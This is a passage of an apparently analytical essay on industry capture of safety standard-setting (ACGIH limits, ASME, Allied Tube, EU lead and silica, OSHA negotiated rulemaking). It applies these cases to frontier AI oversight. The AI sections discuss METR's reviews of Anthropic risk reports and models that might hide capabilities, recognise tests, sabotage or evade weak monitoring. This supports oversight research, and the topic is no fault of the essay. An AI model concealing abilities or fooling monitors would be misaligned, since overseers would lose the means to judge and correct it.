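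AI may not resemble the second column, even though a lab that evades a safety rule could cause enormous harm, because the payoffs need not be symmetrical. If they differ, the formulas in *Tripartism* imply that punishment stops once α exceeds L/(L+G), where L is what the regulator loses by tolerating a cheat and G is what the firm gains by cheating. For a frontier lab, G could be enormous too. A regulator that cannot tell whether a lab has raised the risk of a catastrophe may also treat L as small.

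### Adding a third party, and what critics say

Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy, which they call tripartism, is to make a public-interest group a full participant in regulation. The group could be a union, an environmental group or, if the rule concerns the quality of cars, an association of car rental firms. It gets all the information the regulator has, a seat in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court.

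This makes capture more expensive. A firm that wants to cheat safely must win over the regulator and every group that could sue, but it gains no more than before. In the example with S = 0, a firm in a hostile relationship with its regulator gains T−P, or 4, if the regulator starts to ignore its cheating. Suppose winning over each body costs 1.5. Capturing the regulator alone costs 1.5, and capturing one group as well costs 3, which is still less than the gain. With two groups the cost rises to 4.5, and the firm does better not to capture any of them. Some activists cannot be won over at any price, in which case the money spent on everyone else is wasted.

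The obvious objection is that the groups meant to prevent capture could be captured themselves. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that members can vote out leaders who sell out, and that outsiders can found a rival group. Even a group that doesn't take part may have some effect. The Australian consumer federation sometimes declined a committee seat but asked for the drafts and minutes, so the committee knew it might join later. Ross Cheit, who studied American safety standards, doubts that potential participants have much influence and thinks the actual participants matter more.

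A guardian may also pursue its own interest. An environmental group can lose donations if it becomes conciliatory, and a union leader may win more votes with a glorious defeat than with a quiet settlement. Scholz compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states and found it less effective where workers were more involved. However, he measured involvement by complaints per worker, and poor enforcement may itself cause complaints. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that exclusion makes groups more combative, because a group that cannot see whether a firm is cheating does best to attack every time. They worry more that guardians will be too weak. In one American programme that gave workers seats on site safety committees, a worker representative recalled that the superintendent on his committee settled disputes by announcing his decision without giving reasons.

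*Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critical reply, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underrate how subtly interest groups exert influence, and that empowering more of them will probably not serve the general welfare. In *Virtuous Capture*, Wansley reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that legislators should harness self-interest by strengthening groups that will profit from good regulation. He credits such groups with rules on air bags, toxic waste and climate change that powerful industries had blocked. An insurer that has to pay for AI accidents might have a similar motive to press for strict standards.

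Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case as purely theoretical. Their model covers only the enforcement of existing rules, and they say that a single group would be too narrow a basis for writing new ones. They also say the scheme fails "where there is no power base and no information base" for the weaker party.

### Exposure limits from the companies' own files

The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) is a private association, despite its name. Its first members were government officials, and academics and industry consultants joined within a few years. Since 1946 it has published exposure limits for workplace chemicals, which it calls threshold limit values. ACGIH's *Operations Manual TLV CS* (2021) describes them as guidelines from a committee that the association's board appoints. But West Germany, Britain, Japan and Sweden based their official lists on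 these limits, and the United States wrote the 1968 limits into law.

*Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (Castleman and Ziem, 1988) examined the reasons the association had published for each limit. The limits for 104 of the nearly 600 substances relied heavily on unpublished communications from companies, and for 15 of these the committee had no other source. Most of that material could not be checked. Dow sent nothing when asked about 33 chemicals. Some of the information had never been written down, because company staff gave it to the committee by telephone.

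In the 1970s the committee also gave employees of Dow and DuPont the main responsibility for chemicals that their own companies made. The DuPont representative handled dimethyl sulphate, a probable carcinogen of which DuPont was the only American producer. Germany had cut its limit to 0.01 parts per million (ppm) in 1971. In 1977 the committee chose 0.1 ppm, ten times the German limit. The Dow representative handled vinyl chloride, which had killed workers by causing a liver cancer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set a limit of 1 ppm in 1974, which the industry met while continuing to grow. Three years later the committee chose 5 ppm.

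Industry influence is easiest to see in the limits for two lead compounds used in petrol. In 1967 Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's foremost medical expert, privately urged the committee's chairman, Herbert Stokinger, to drop both limits "with the least possible fanfare". Instead, the committee announced in January 1968 that it was considering lowering them. On 1 April a DuPont employee reported that workers exposed to more than the existing limit had nearly normal levels of lead in their urine. The committee met over the next two days, raised one limit by a third and doubled the other. Castleman and Ziem found no written version of the report and think it was probably a telephone call.

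Companies did not always cooperate with the committee. In 1964 Stokinger tried announcing new limits in advance, and several companies then sent data, but in 1969 he still called the chemical industry's contribution of data "pathetic". The lead case shows the weakness of his tactic, since a company that fears a stricter limit will send whatever data favour a looser one. Castleman and Ziem's *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists* (1994) reprints a 1966 DuPont memo that calls reporting data to the association particularly important "where Du Pont feels that the TLV presently is too low". Hervey Elkins, a longtime committee member, complained in 1975 that industry representatives often recommended limits far above those their companies used in their own plants.

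Close contact with companies does not prove that the limits were bad. In *But They Are Not Thresholds*, Roach and Rappaport (1990) tested the limits separately against the human exposure studies that the committee had cited. In the studies behind the 1976 limits, 17% of the people exposed at or below the limit had suffered some adverse effect, compared with 14% for the 1986 limits. In both years, the limits correlated much more closely with the exposures measured in the studies than with harm. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the limits mostly recorded the exposure levels industry had already achieved.

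That correlation also has a more innocent explanation. Firms presumably control very toxic substances more tightly, so low exposures and low limits would go together even if no company had influenced anyone. The typical study was also small, with about ten people, and many of the effects were irritation of the eyes or throat. The committee's reading of its sources is harder to explain away. For 21 of the 28 substances that Roach and Rappaport checked in detail, the original researchers had reported adverse effects below the limit.

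The association's defenders said the limits rested on health evidence. Ernest Mastromatteo, who chaired the committee in the late 1980s, described them as recommendations drawn from the published science and acknowledged that they might not protect unusually susceptible workers. An earlier chairman argued that the committee had to seek information from every source, including industry. The association also pointed out that the company representatives were consultants without an official vote. Stokinger went furthest, saying that in more than 40 years no serious harm had occurred at exposures within the limits.

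Benzene is a strong counterexample. Dow's doctors counted four deaths from one type of leukaemia in a group of workers where they expected 0.9. An OSHA scientist put the group's average exposure at 5.5 ppm, when the association's limit was 10, though some of the workers may have had higher exposures at times. But the association's 1986 documentation still cited unpublished Dow work from 1975 as showing no excess deaths in the same workforce. The point about votes is also weak, because the consultants had the main responsibility for reviewing the evidence on their own companies' major products. The committee had about $30,000 a year and spent most of it on travel, so its members did the research in their own time. It only occasionally tried to include a union hygienist.

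Either a rule against relying on unpublished data or a paid scientist working for the unions would have exposed most of these problems. Balanced voting would have helped much less, because the company representatives had no votes.

### A competitor answers its own question

In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the US Supreme Court ruled on a case in which a company used an official position on a standards committee against a rival. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a boiler safety code that 46 states had adopted. One section covers devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel, a small newcomer, sold one with a time delay, and in 1971 it won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller.

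A McDonnell & Miller vice-president, John James, was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this section. He and the subcommittee's chairman, who worked for a boiler insurer, helped write a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and they worded it to get the answer no. ASME's staff routinely passed the letter to the chairman, who could answer without consulting the other members as long as he treated the reply as unofficial. His reply went out on ASME's letterhead and implied that the delay was dangerous. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

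Hydrolevel found out from a former customer and asked for a correction. James, who by then chaired the subcommittee, stayed out of its discussion but helped draft a crucial sentence of the reply, which left doubt about the safety of time delays even though it said the code did not forbid them. ASME later reviewed his conduct and cleared him, without knowing that he had worked on the original letter. His role came out after a newspaper investigation and Senate hearings.

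The Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law by six votes to three, even though the society had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Court reasoned that ASME was best placed to prevent abuse of its reputation, and would try harder if it had to pay damages for that abuse.

Disclosing who had written the question would have helped Hydrolevel, as would a rule that nobody may interpret the code when their employer's sales are at stake. A larger committee with balanced seats would not have helped, because one man could still answer for the whole committee. Hydrolevel did in effect have an appeal, but it went back to the subcommittee that had caused the trouble.

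### A packed meeting

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association publishes. In 1980 Indian Head, which made plastic conduit for electrical wiring, asked the association to approve plastic as well as steel. An expert panel agreed, and the proposal went to the association's annual meeting, where any member who attended could vote.

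Before the association voted on a proposal to allow plastic conduit, Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, met with other steel companies and their sales agents. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied Tube alone recruited 155, including employees from unrelated divisions and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies paid more than $100,000 in fees and expenses. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

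Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which replied that the steel companies had circumvented the rules without breaking them. Indian Head then sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which was tripled under antitrust law. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict by seven votes to two. Allied Tube had argued that its actions were lobbying protected by the US Constitution, because governments adopt the code into law. The Court rejected this because the association was not a legislature and its members included companies with an economic interest in restraining competition.

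The steel companies may have had a point about safety. Scientific evidence supported the concern that plastic conduit could give off toxic fumes in a fire, and the jury accepted that Allied Tube had acted at least in part on a genuine belief that the product was unsafe. But the recruits' votes did not settle that question, and many of them could not follow the technical discussion. The obvious remedy is to balance the voting at every stage. The association had done this on its committees but not at the final meeting. The failed appeal shows that a review body also needs the power to overturn a decision that follows the rules but defeats their purpose.

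### Which safeguards would matter most for AI labs

| Safeguard | Cases that support it | How a lab could still get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced voting blocs at every stage | Allied Tube | Supply the facts on which the other blocs vote |
| Disclosure of interests and of data | ACGIH, Hydrolevel | Release summaries and keep unfavourable test results |
| Funded opponents | ACGIH | Hire the best of them, or refuse them access to models |
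| Appeal to people outside the committee | Hydrolevel, Allied Tube | Drag out the case until newer models replace the one at issue |

Balanced blocs and appeals are the easiest of these to set up, since they mostly require a good rulebook. For frontier labs, they would probably achieve the least on their own, because unions, consumer groups and academics could hold two-thirds of the votes on an AI safety committee and still have to rely on the labs' account of what the models can do.

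The two lawsuits also make appeals look more effective than they would be for AI safety standards. In each, a company that had lost sales could afford lawyers and had a claim under antitrust law. Workers who handled leaded petrol had no such claim against ACGIH, and outsiders didn't piece together what had happened until 20 years later. If a weak standard suited every frontier lab, no competitor would have a reason to challenge it.

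Disclosure of data should come first, and it should go further than Ayres and Braithwaite propose. They would give the public-interest group whatever the regulator has, which is not enough when the regulator has little. The ACGIH committee had little more than letters and telephone calls. For an AI standard, outsiders would need the labs' complete test records, including the tests that went badly, and the ability to run their own tests. A slightly modified version of Stokinger's tactic could also help. The committee could propose a strict rule by default, disregard favourable telephone calls, and relax the rule only for a lab that hands over all its evidence in writing.

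Funded opponents are almost as important, because somebody has to read what the labs disclose. Roach and Rappaport needed only the studies the ACGIH committee had cited, so anyone with enough time could have done the same work years earlier.

Labs have good reasons to keep some results private, such as tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Those results would have to go to a few vetted experts under confidentiality rules. If the experts depend on a lab's goodwill for access, they have a reason to go easy on it, as American academics once did when chemical companies paid for their research. A legal right of access, and funding from a levy that labs cannot withhold, would remove much of that pressure.

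## Technical competence: how scientific evidence enters a negotiated limit

ACGIH's limits went wrong partly because one committee both judged the science and chose the number. European governments divide the work so that scientists first describe what a substance does to people at different concentrations, and employers, unions and officials then argue about the limit. Politics can still affect the result, but outsiders can compare the number the scientists proposed with the one that became law and ask who changed it.

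### Health-based and feasibility-based limits

A health-based limit is the concentration that workers could breathe for a whole career without harm, as far as the evidence shows. A feasibility-based limit is the lowest level that industry can reach with available equipment, at a cost the authorities consider bearable. A health-based limit is possible only if the substance does no damage below some dose. For many carcinogens scientists have found no such dose, so they can only estimate how many workers will fall ill at each concentration, and somebody else has to decide what number is acceptable.

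Countries differ in when they move from scientific review to bargaining. The Nordic Expert Group, a panel of toxicologists from the Nordic countries, has written criteria documents since 1977. Each one reviews the studies on a substance, identifies the critical effect (usually the harm that appears at the lowest exposure) and describes how that effect grows with dose. The documents don't propose limits, and each country's authorities use them to set their own.

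Dutch scientists go further, because the Netherlands settled in advance how much cancer risk it would tolerate. A committee of the Health Council, an independent scientific body, calculates two concentrations for a carcinogen with no safe dose. At the higher one, 40 years of exposure would cause 4 extra cases of cancer per 1,000 workers, and at the lower one, 4 per 100,000. A tripartite committee of the Social and Economic Council then advises how close to the lower concentration industry can get, and the ministry sets the limit. Employers and unions can argue about cost, but they aren't supposed to dispute the toxicology or the tolerable number of cancers.

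France also separates the stages of setting a limit. ANSES, the French agency for health and safety, describes three phases and carries out only the first, the independent scientific assessment (ANSES, 2017).

### Lead, from scientific opinion to directive

In the EU, the Scientific Committee on Occupational Exposure Limits (SCOEL) did the scientific work for many years. The Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC), part of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), took over in 2019. The bargaining starts in the Advisory Committee on Safety and Health at Work, a tripartite body with three members from each EU country. The European Commission also consults the social partners separately, estimates costs and benefits, and proposes a directive. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can amend the proposal before they adopt it, and national governments then write it into their own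 law.

Lead went through all of these stages. It damages the nervous system and harms unborn children, and 50,000 to 150,000 workers in the EU are exposed to it, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2023). The EU regulates lead levels in the air and in workers' blood.

| Stage | Lead in air (micrograms per cubic metre) | Lead in blood (micrograms per litre) |
|---|---|---|
| Limits dating from 1982 | 150 | 700 |
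| ECHA's scientific report | 30 | 150 |
| RAC's opinion, June 2020 | 4 | 150 |
| Commission's proposal, February 2023 | 30 | 150 |
| Directive, March 2024 | 30 | 300 until the end of 2028, then 150 |

The scientists agreed on the blood limit, and it came through the negotiations unchanged apart from the delay. They disagreed about the air limit, and the negotiators chose the higher of the two proposed figures, which was seven and a half times what RAC had recommended. The American Industrial Hygiene Association's *European Agency Proposes OEL for Lead, Notations for Diisocyanates* reports that ECHA's own staff had first suggested that figure, 30 micrograms per cubic metre, so the outcome doesn't show that employers won on air and lost on blood. Air readings are also a poor guide to how much lead reaches the blood, because workers swallow lead from their hands. RAC's opinion, which ECHA published,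 treats the air limit as a complement to the blood limit and warns that meeting the air limit may not be enough to keep workers below the blood limit.

The agreed limit still leaves some people unprotected. RAC stated that neither of its limits would prevent harm to a developing foetus. According to parliamentary amendments on Parltrack, the tripartite committee suggested keeping blood lead in women of childbearing age within the normal range for the general population. The European Union says in the directive's preamble that limits should rest on scientific evidence and on "a thorough assessment of the socioeconomic impact".

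The transition period was also negotiable. AIHA's *EU Lowers Exposure Limits for Lead, Establishes Limits for Diisocyanates* (2024) explains that the higher blood limit gives firms time to adapt. Ireland was due to apply that limit from 10 April 2026, according to *Lead and its compounds*, a guide from the Irish safety authority (HSA). The final blood limit will take effect eight and a half years after RAC recommended it.

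Negotiators can also send a question back to the scientists. The Commission asked RAC for an opinion on cadmium so that the committee could weigh technical concerns that had come up in negotiations. ECHA published its report in September 2020 and gave interested parties about two months to comment before RAC formed its view. Under this procedure, an employer who disputes the science has to do so in writing, where a union's toxicologist can answer. This is slower than lobbying a sympathetic committee member privately, but much harder to abuse.

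### Crystalline silica and the agreement without a number

Crystalline silica is a mineral in sand, stone and concrete. Cutting or grinding these materials releases fine dust, which causes silicosis and lung cancer. In 2003 SCOEL advised that a European limit should lie below 0.05 milligrams per cubic metre. The EU did not adopt a binding limit until 2017, when it set one of 0.1 milligrams per cubic metre.

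In April 2006, employers' associations from more than a dozen industries that handle silica signed an agreement with two European trade union federations. The signatories promised to follow a guide to good practice, monitor dust, train workers and report on progress every two years, but they set no new exposure limit. The construction industry, which employs a large share of the exposed workers, did not join.

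Critics in the union movement charged that the agreement would delay a binding limit by giving the Commission a reason to wait. The dates fit this charge, but the United States was also slow, and it had no such agreement. OSHA had a draft rule for small businesses to review by 2003, but it didn't issue the final rule until 2016, only a year before the EU acted. Slow officials and determined opponents were evidently enough to hold up its silica limit for 13 years. The European agreement probably made waiting easier, but it is unlikely to explain the whole delay.

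The American limit is 0.05, half the European one. For its rule, OSHA estimated how many of every 1,000 workers would die as a result of breathing silica at a given level for 45 years:

| Cause of death | At 0.1 mg/m³ (EU limit) | At 0.05 mg/m³ (US limit) |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 11 to 54 | 5 to 23 |
| Silicosis and other non-cancerous lung disease | 85 | 44 |
| Kidney disease | 39 | 32 |

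These estimates are for people who spend their entire careers at the limit, and most workers are exposed to less. Even so, on OSHA's figures, even the stricter limit carries a greater cancer risk than the Dutch ceiling of 4 per 1,000. OSHA published an estimate of the deaths its limit would allow and acknowledged that the remaining risk was significant. It stopped at 0.05 because it concluded that most of the affected workplaces could not reliably achieve 0.025.

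Industry groups also argued that laboratories could not measure silica accurately at such low levels. OSHA reviewed the evidence on sampling and disagreed. A party that dislikes a limit has a motive to dispute the measurement, so someone without a stake in the outcome must be able to settle the dispute.

### What could serve as a criteria document for AI

A criteria document for AI would have to show negotiators what a model can do, what harm could follow and how likely that harm is. Three kinds of work supply part of this information. Capability evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a network. Risk thresholds are the results at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants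 and railways.

Capability evaluations resemble air sampling, but the tests go out of date quickly. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed, and METR could not put an upper bound on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model misread instructions and made poor choices in open-ended work. METR also based this judgement on past trends and some information from Anthropic.

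By September the balance had shifted further towards the company's evidence. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. This doesn't mean the scores were wrong, but METR could repeat the tests only on terms that Anthropic granted, whereas an outside toxicologist can buy the chemical and repeat the experiment.

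The deeper difficulty is inferring risk from a test score. In *Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) set out research priorities after a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff of competing American labs and researchers from Chinese institutions. They write that benchmarks fail to capture the complexity of real use, and that small changes in test design can greatly change what a test seems to show about a model's values. They list precise and repeatable measurement of AI risk as an important open area of research. They also note that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins, so the labs should have an interest in it.

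Toxicologists learned how silica dose relates to death by counting dead miners and foundry workers. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and collecting them would mean letting catastrophes happen. Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in managing frontier AI risk into three types: disagreement about the science, conflict with established methods of risk management, and failure to apply methods that experts already accept. More negotiation might fix the third type, but it will not produce the missing science.

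Another problem is that each lab can change its own thresholds. The changes listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, include updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons. A company may have good reasons to redefine a threshold it wrote when models were weaker, but an employer that redefined its own exposure limit between inspections would get little credit for staying below it.

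Outsiders may also disagree about whether a model has crossed the limit. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Readers cannot easily judge this for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Even people who saw all of that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

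### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing to a safety case that a frontier lab has published. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of sabotage by the company's own models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic did not call the pilot a safety case because it did not claim to show that the risk was below a level fixed beforehand. In Dutch terms, the company estimated the risk without an agreed ceiling.

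The August 2026 report's section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, bases its argument on eight claims, which a critic can attack one at a time. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide. Others are that known misalignment would do little harm, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if it had.

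Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR in October. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions at its request.

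Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk in July 2026 was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk.

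One reason to share that doubt is that they relied on a single company document, so they could not look for problems that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic's own list of limitations gives other reasons. Models may be better at concealment than the company believes, and they may recognise tests more often, which would make good behaviour during a test weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Capabilities could also jump suddenly as models grow, which matters a great deal when limited capability is the main reason for thinking a model safe.

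A calculation shows how much this doubt matters. Suppose reviewers initially put the chance that a model is dangerously misaligned at 10%, and suppose their checks never raise a false alarm. If the checks would catch 90% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If they would catch only 30%, the chance is still about 7%. A lab and its critics who disagreed only about the detection rate could therefore reach estimates of the danger that differ more than sixfold from the same clean result.

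METR's earlier reviews found similar gaps. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the model had been in use for weeks without serious trouble, but it considered several of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic planned revisions, and METR updated its review to account for them. So outside criticism can improve the document even when the critic has no power over the decision.

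All of these reviews respond to a text that the developer wrote about its own product, whereas toxicologists with no stake in a chemical write its criteria document. An independent body could do the same for AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in one assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act without authorisation. A shared assessment lets negotiators compare labs on the same questions, which no lab chooses for itself. But participation was voluntary, so a lab with something to hide could stay away.

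### Bargaining without an agreed measure of risk

Parties probably need to agree on how to measure a risk before they can bargain over how much of it to accept. If a lab thinks the chance of disaster is one in a million and its critics think it is one in twenty, averaging the two estimates would satisfy neither.

Workplace rules show that a limit can be set without close agreement on the size of the risk. OSHA set a limit for silica even though its estimates of lung cancer deaths at a given level of exposure differed almost fivefold. Regulators did need an accepted way to measure silica in air and good evidence that less of it is safer. AI negotiators could likewise agree that a high score on hacking tests triggers tighter security, without agreeing on how many attacks would follow. However, a numerical limit would give false comfort if a model might hide its abilities.

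In that case the parties can bargain over process, disclosure and the burden of proof instead. Safety law already includes some rules of this kind. European employers who use carcinogens must replace them where technically possible, or else enclose the process or reduce exposure as far as they can. That duty applies whether or not anyone agrees on how many cancers a given exposure causes.

METR and Anthropic already negotiate disclosure. In October, Anthropic held a veto over METR's review. Under the terms of the November assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers about any redactions and whether the missing material mattered to the findings. Neither side had to change its estimate of the risk to agree to those terms. Negotiators could settle in the same way how many days evaluators get with a model, or who may see the unredacted evidence, and an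 inspector could use a calendar and a list of names to check compliance.

The burden of proof would be harder to agree on. At present a lab may go ahead unless somebody shows that its model is dangerous. If the lab had to show that the model was safe, METR's October review would count against the lab, even though METR thought the risk was low. Shifting the burden wouldn't entirely solve the measurement problem, because the parties would still have to decide what evidence is good enough. No lab would sign if they demanded certainty, since that would in effect ban the model, but the burden would be meaningless if they accepted any well-written argument. A workable rule would probably name specific evidence, such as a test in which outsiders train a model to misbehave and the lab's monitors have to catch it.

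Process rules also carry the danger that critics saw in the silica agreement. A lab could complete every assessment on time and still release a dangerous model, while legislators cite the assessments as a reason not to act. The 2006 agreement set no date after which a limit would apply if the promised practices failed to protect workers. The lead directive sets the stricter blood limit in advance and gives firms until the end of 2028 to prepare. An AI agreement could likewise cap certain uses of a model from a fixed date unless an independent body confirms by then that the evaluations work. The labs would then have their own reason to fund better measurement.

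## Consensus and delay: the record of negotiated rulemaking in the United States

Fixing a date in advance only helps if the parties can agree on a text and the government can issue it in reasonable time. Since the 1980s, American federal agencies have sometimes let the groups affected by a rule draft it. Two such committees wrote construction safety rules, one for erecting steel frames and one for cranes. The steel committee took 18 months to agree and the crane committee took 12. Yet each rule took 97 months, just over eight years, from OSHA's announcement that it would form a committee to the publication of the final text.

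### How the procedure works

OSHA's *Safety Standards for Cranes and Derricks* (2002), the notice that announced the crane committee, sets out most of the procedure.

1. The agency finds out whether negotiation could work. It may hire a convenor, who interviews firms, unions and other groups and reports on who has a stake, what they disagree about and whether they would bargain in good faith.
2. The agency publishes a notice of intent that lists the affected interests and invites nominations. Anyone who feels left out can apply for a seat.
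3. The agency appoints a committee of up to 25 people and takes a seat on it. A trained facilitator chairs the meetings but has no say in the content.
4. The committee meets in public until it reaches consensus. Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 this means unanimous agreement among the interests, unless the committee adopts another definition. Most standards committees ask for less.
5. The agency publishes the committee's text as its proposed rule, along with an explanation and an estimate of the costs.
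6. Anyone may comment, including members of the committee, and OSHA holds a hearing if somebody asks for one.
7. The agency issues a final rule based on the whole record.
8. People whom the rule harms can challenge it in court, where judges give it no extra deference for being the product of negotiation.

In ordinary rulemaking, agency staff write the proposal without the first four steps. Negotiation therefore adds work at the start and has to save time later to justify that work. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, points out that the resulting agreement is not binding. The agency promises only to use the committee's text "to the maximum extent possible" within its legal duties.

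### Harter's case for negotiation

The lawyer Philip Harter made the best-known case for the procedure in a 1982 article, *Negotiating Regulations*. He argued that in ordinary rulemaking, each side writes with a future judge in mind. It takes an extreme position, withholds facts that would help its opponents and never has to reveal which of its demands matter most. Parties who meet face to face can trade points they care little about for ones they care about a great deal. They are also unlikely to sue over a text they helped to write.

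Harter did not think negotiation would suit every rule. The interests had to be few enough to negotiate as one group, with several issues to trade and no party strong enough to dictate the result. The parties also had to believe that a decision would come whether or not they agreed.

Congress passed the Negotiated Rulemaking Act in 1990 and made it permanent in 1996. Supporters could point to an earlier experiment, the National Coal Policy Project of the late 1970s, in which environmental groups and industry agreed on several hundred proposals. But most of those proposals never became law, as Coglianese recounts in *Assessing Consensus* (1997).

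### The steel erection committee

OSHA began redrafting its steel erection rule in 1984. When contractors and unions asked for a negotiation in 1990, it refused because it expected to publish its own proposal soon, but it never published that proposal. An outside consultant then recommended negotiation, and in December 1992 OSHA announced that it would form a committee. It hired Harter as facilitator.

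OSHA's *Safety Standards for Steel Erection* (1994) lists the committee's 20 members. Seven came from unions, including three from the ironworkers' union. Nine came from the industry, mostly from building and engineering firms, and four came from government bodies, including OSHA. The Steel Joist Institute, which represents makers of the light steel beams that hold up roofs and floors, had no seat.

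The hardest question was how high people could work before their employer had to protect them from falling. The threshold was 6 feet in most construction but 25 or 30 feet in steelwork, depending on the building. The ironworkers' union opposed a low limit for connectors, who fasten each beam as the crane delivers it. Connectors told the committee that they had survived collapses only because they were not tied to the frame and could jump clear. A critic replied that connectors fall with a collapsing structure whether or not they are tied to it.

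The available figures supported the critics. OSHA's final rule, *Safety Standards for Steel Erection* (2001), cites an 11-year study of deaths in the trade that attributed 24% to slips and 16% to collapses. On those numbers, harnesses would probably save more people than they trapped in collapses. However, the study covered all steelworkers, and connectors may face more collapses than most.

The committee settled the question with a trade. John Molovich of the steelworkers' union wanted the 6-foot limit. According to EHS Today's *Negotiating a Better Standard for Steel Erectors* (2002), he and others accepted a higher limit in return for rules that make collapses less likely, such as four anchor bolts on every column. Most workers would get fall protection above 15 feet, but connectors and workers laying the outer edge of a metal deck could go without it up to 30 feet. Some members agreed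 only after OSHA promised to check the accident figures within three years.

The committee had a text by December 1995, half a year past its 12-month limit. OSHA wrote the supporting analysis, the members signed in July 1997, and OSHA published the proposal in August 1998. Nine days of hearings followed. In December 1999 OSHA showed the committee a draft final rule that required connectors and deck workers to use their fall protection at heights of 15 feet and above.

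Unions and employers were furious. EHS Today's *OSHA Blasted for Changing Steel Erection Standard* reports charges of "betrayal" and "bad faith", and even OSHA's committee member thought the change unfair. Only Molovich defended the agency's right to make it. James Cole of the ironworkers' union submitted a 79-page brief arguing that OSHA could depart from the agreement only if the public comments contained a groundswell of protest or significant new evidence.

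OSHA backed down, and its final rule lets connectors and deck workers go without fall protection at heights up to 30 feet, much as the committee had agreed. EHS Today's *New Steel Erection Standard Issued* (2001) mistakenly repeated the committee's complaint as if it applied to that rule. OSHA explained that it was deferring to the committee's expertise, even though five companies had testified that they already required protection from 6 feet for all steelwork, including connecting. One said the policy had raised productivity and saved lives. OSHA thus had evidence that a stricter rule was practicable, but it kept the looser one largely because the parties had agreed on it.

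The Steel Joist Institute sued OSHA over the rule's requirement that builders bolt long joists in place before welding them. The joists would need bolt holes, and the institute estimated the cost to its industry at $68 million in the first year. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in *Steel Joist Institute v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (2002). OSHA had no record of an injury caused by welding long joists without bolting them first, but the court held that the agency did not have to wait for one before regulating.

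Some of the committee's members also tried to change the terms afterwards. The agreed text required a floor or net within 30 feet below the work. It also banned a type of steel stud on beams until workers had a deck to stand on, because people trip over the studs. In March 2002 OSHA told its inspectors not to penalise breaches of either requirement if every worker had fall protection.

EHS Today's *Steel Erection Compliance Directive Roils Stakeholders* reports that the Associated General Contractors had lobbied for the concession on studs. Its representative on the committee said nobody had consulted him. The concession on floors began with a letter from another committee member, C. Rockwell Turner. Less than a month earlier, he had told the committee that he wanted the standards issued "as written", according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Brief of Respondents* (2010).

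OSHA withdrew both concessions in 2009. For more than seven years, inspectors had enforced requirements weaker than those in the text the committee signed. A group of steel erectors challenged the replacement policy, but the Fourth Circuit ruled in *Steel Erectors Association v. OSHA* (2011) that it had no power to hear the case, because the policy concerned enforcement and did not change the standard.

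### The crane committee

The crane committee had an easier start. OSHA's rule dated from 1971 and did not specifically cover hydraulic cranes, which had since become common. An advisory group had been working on changes since 1998, and everyone involved accepted that the rule needed updating.

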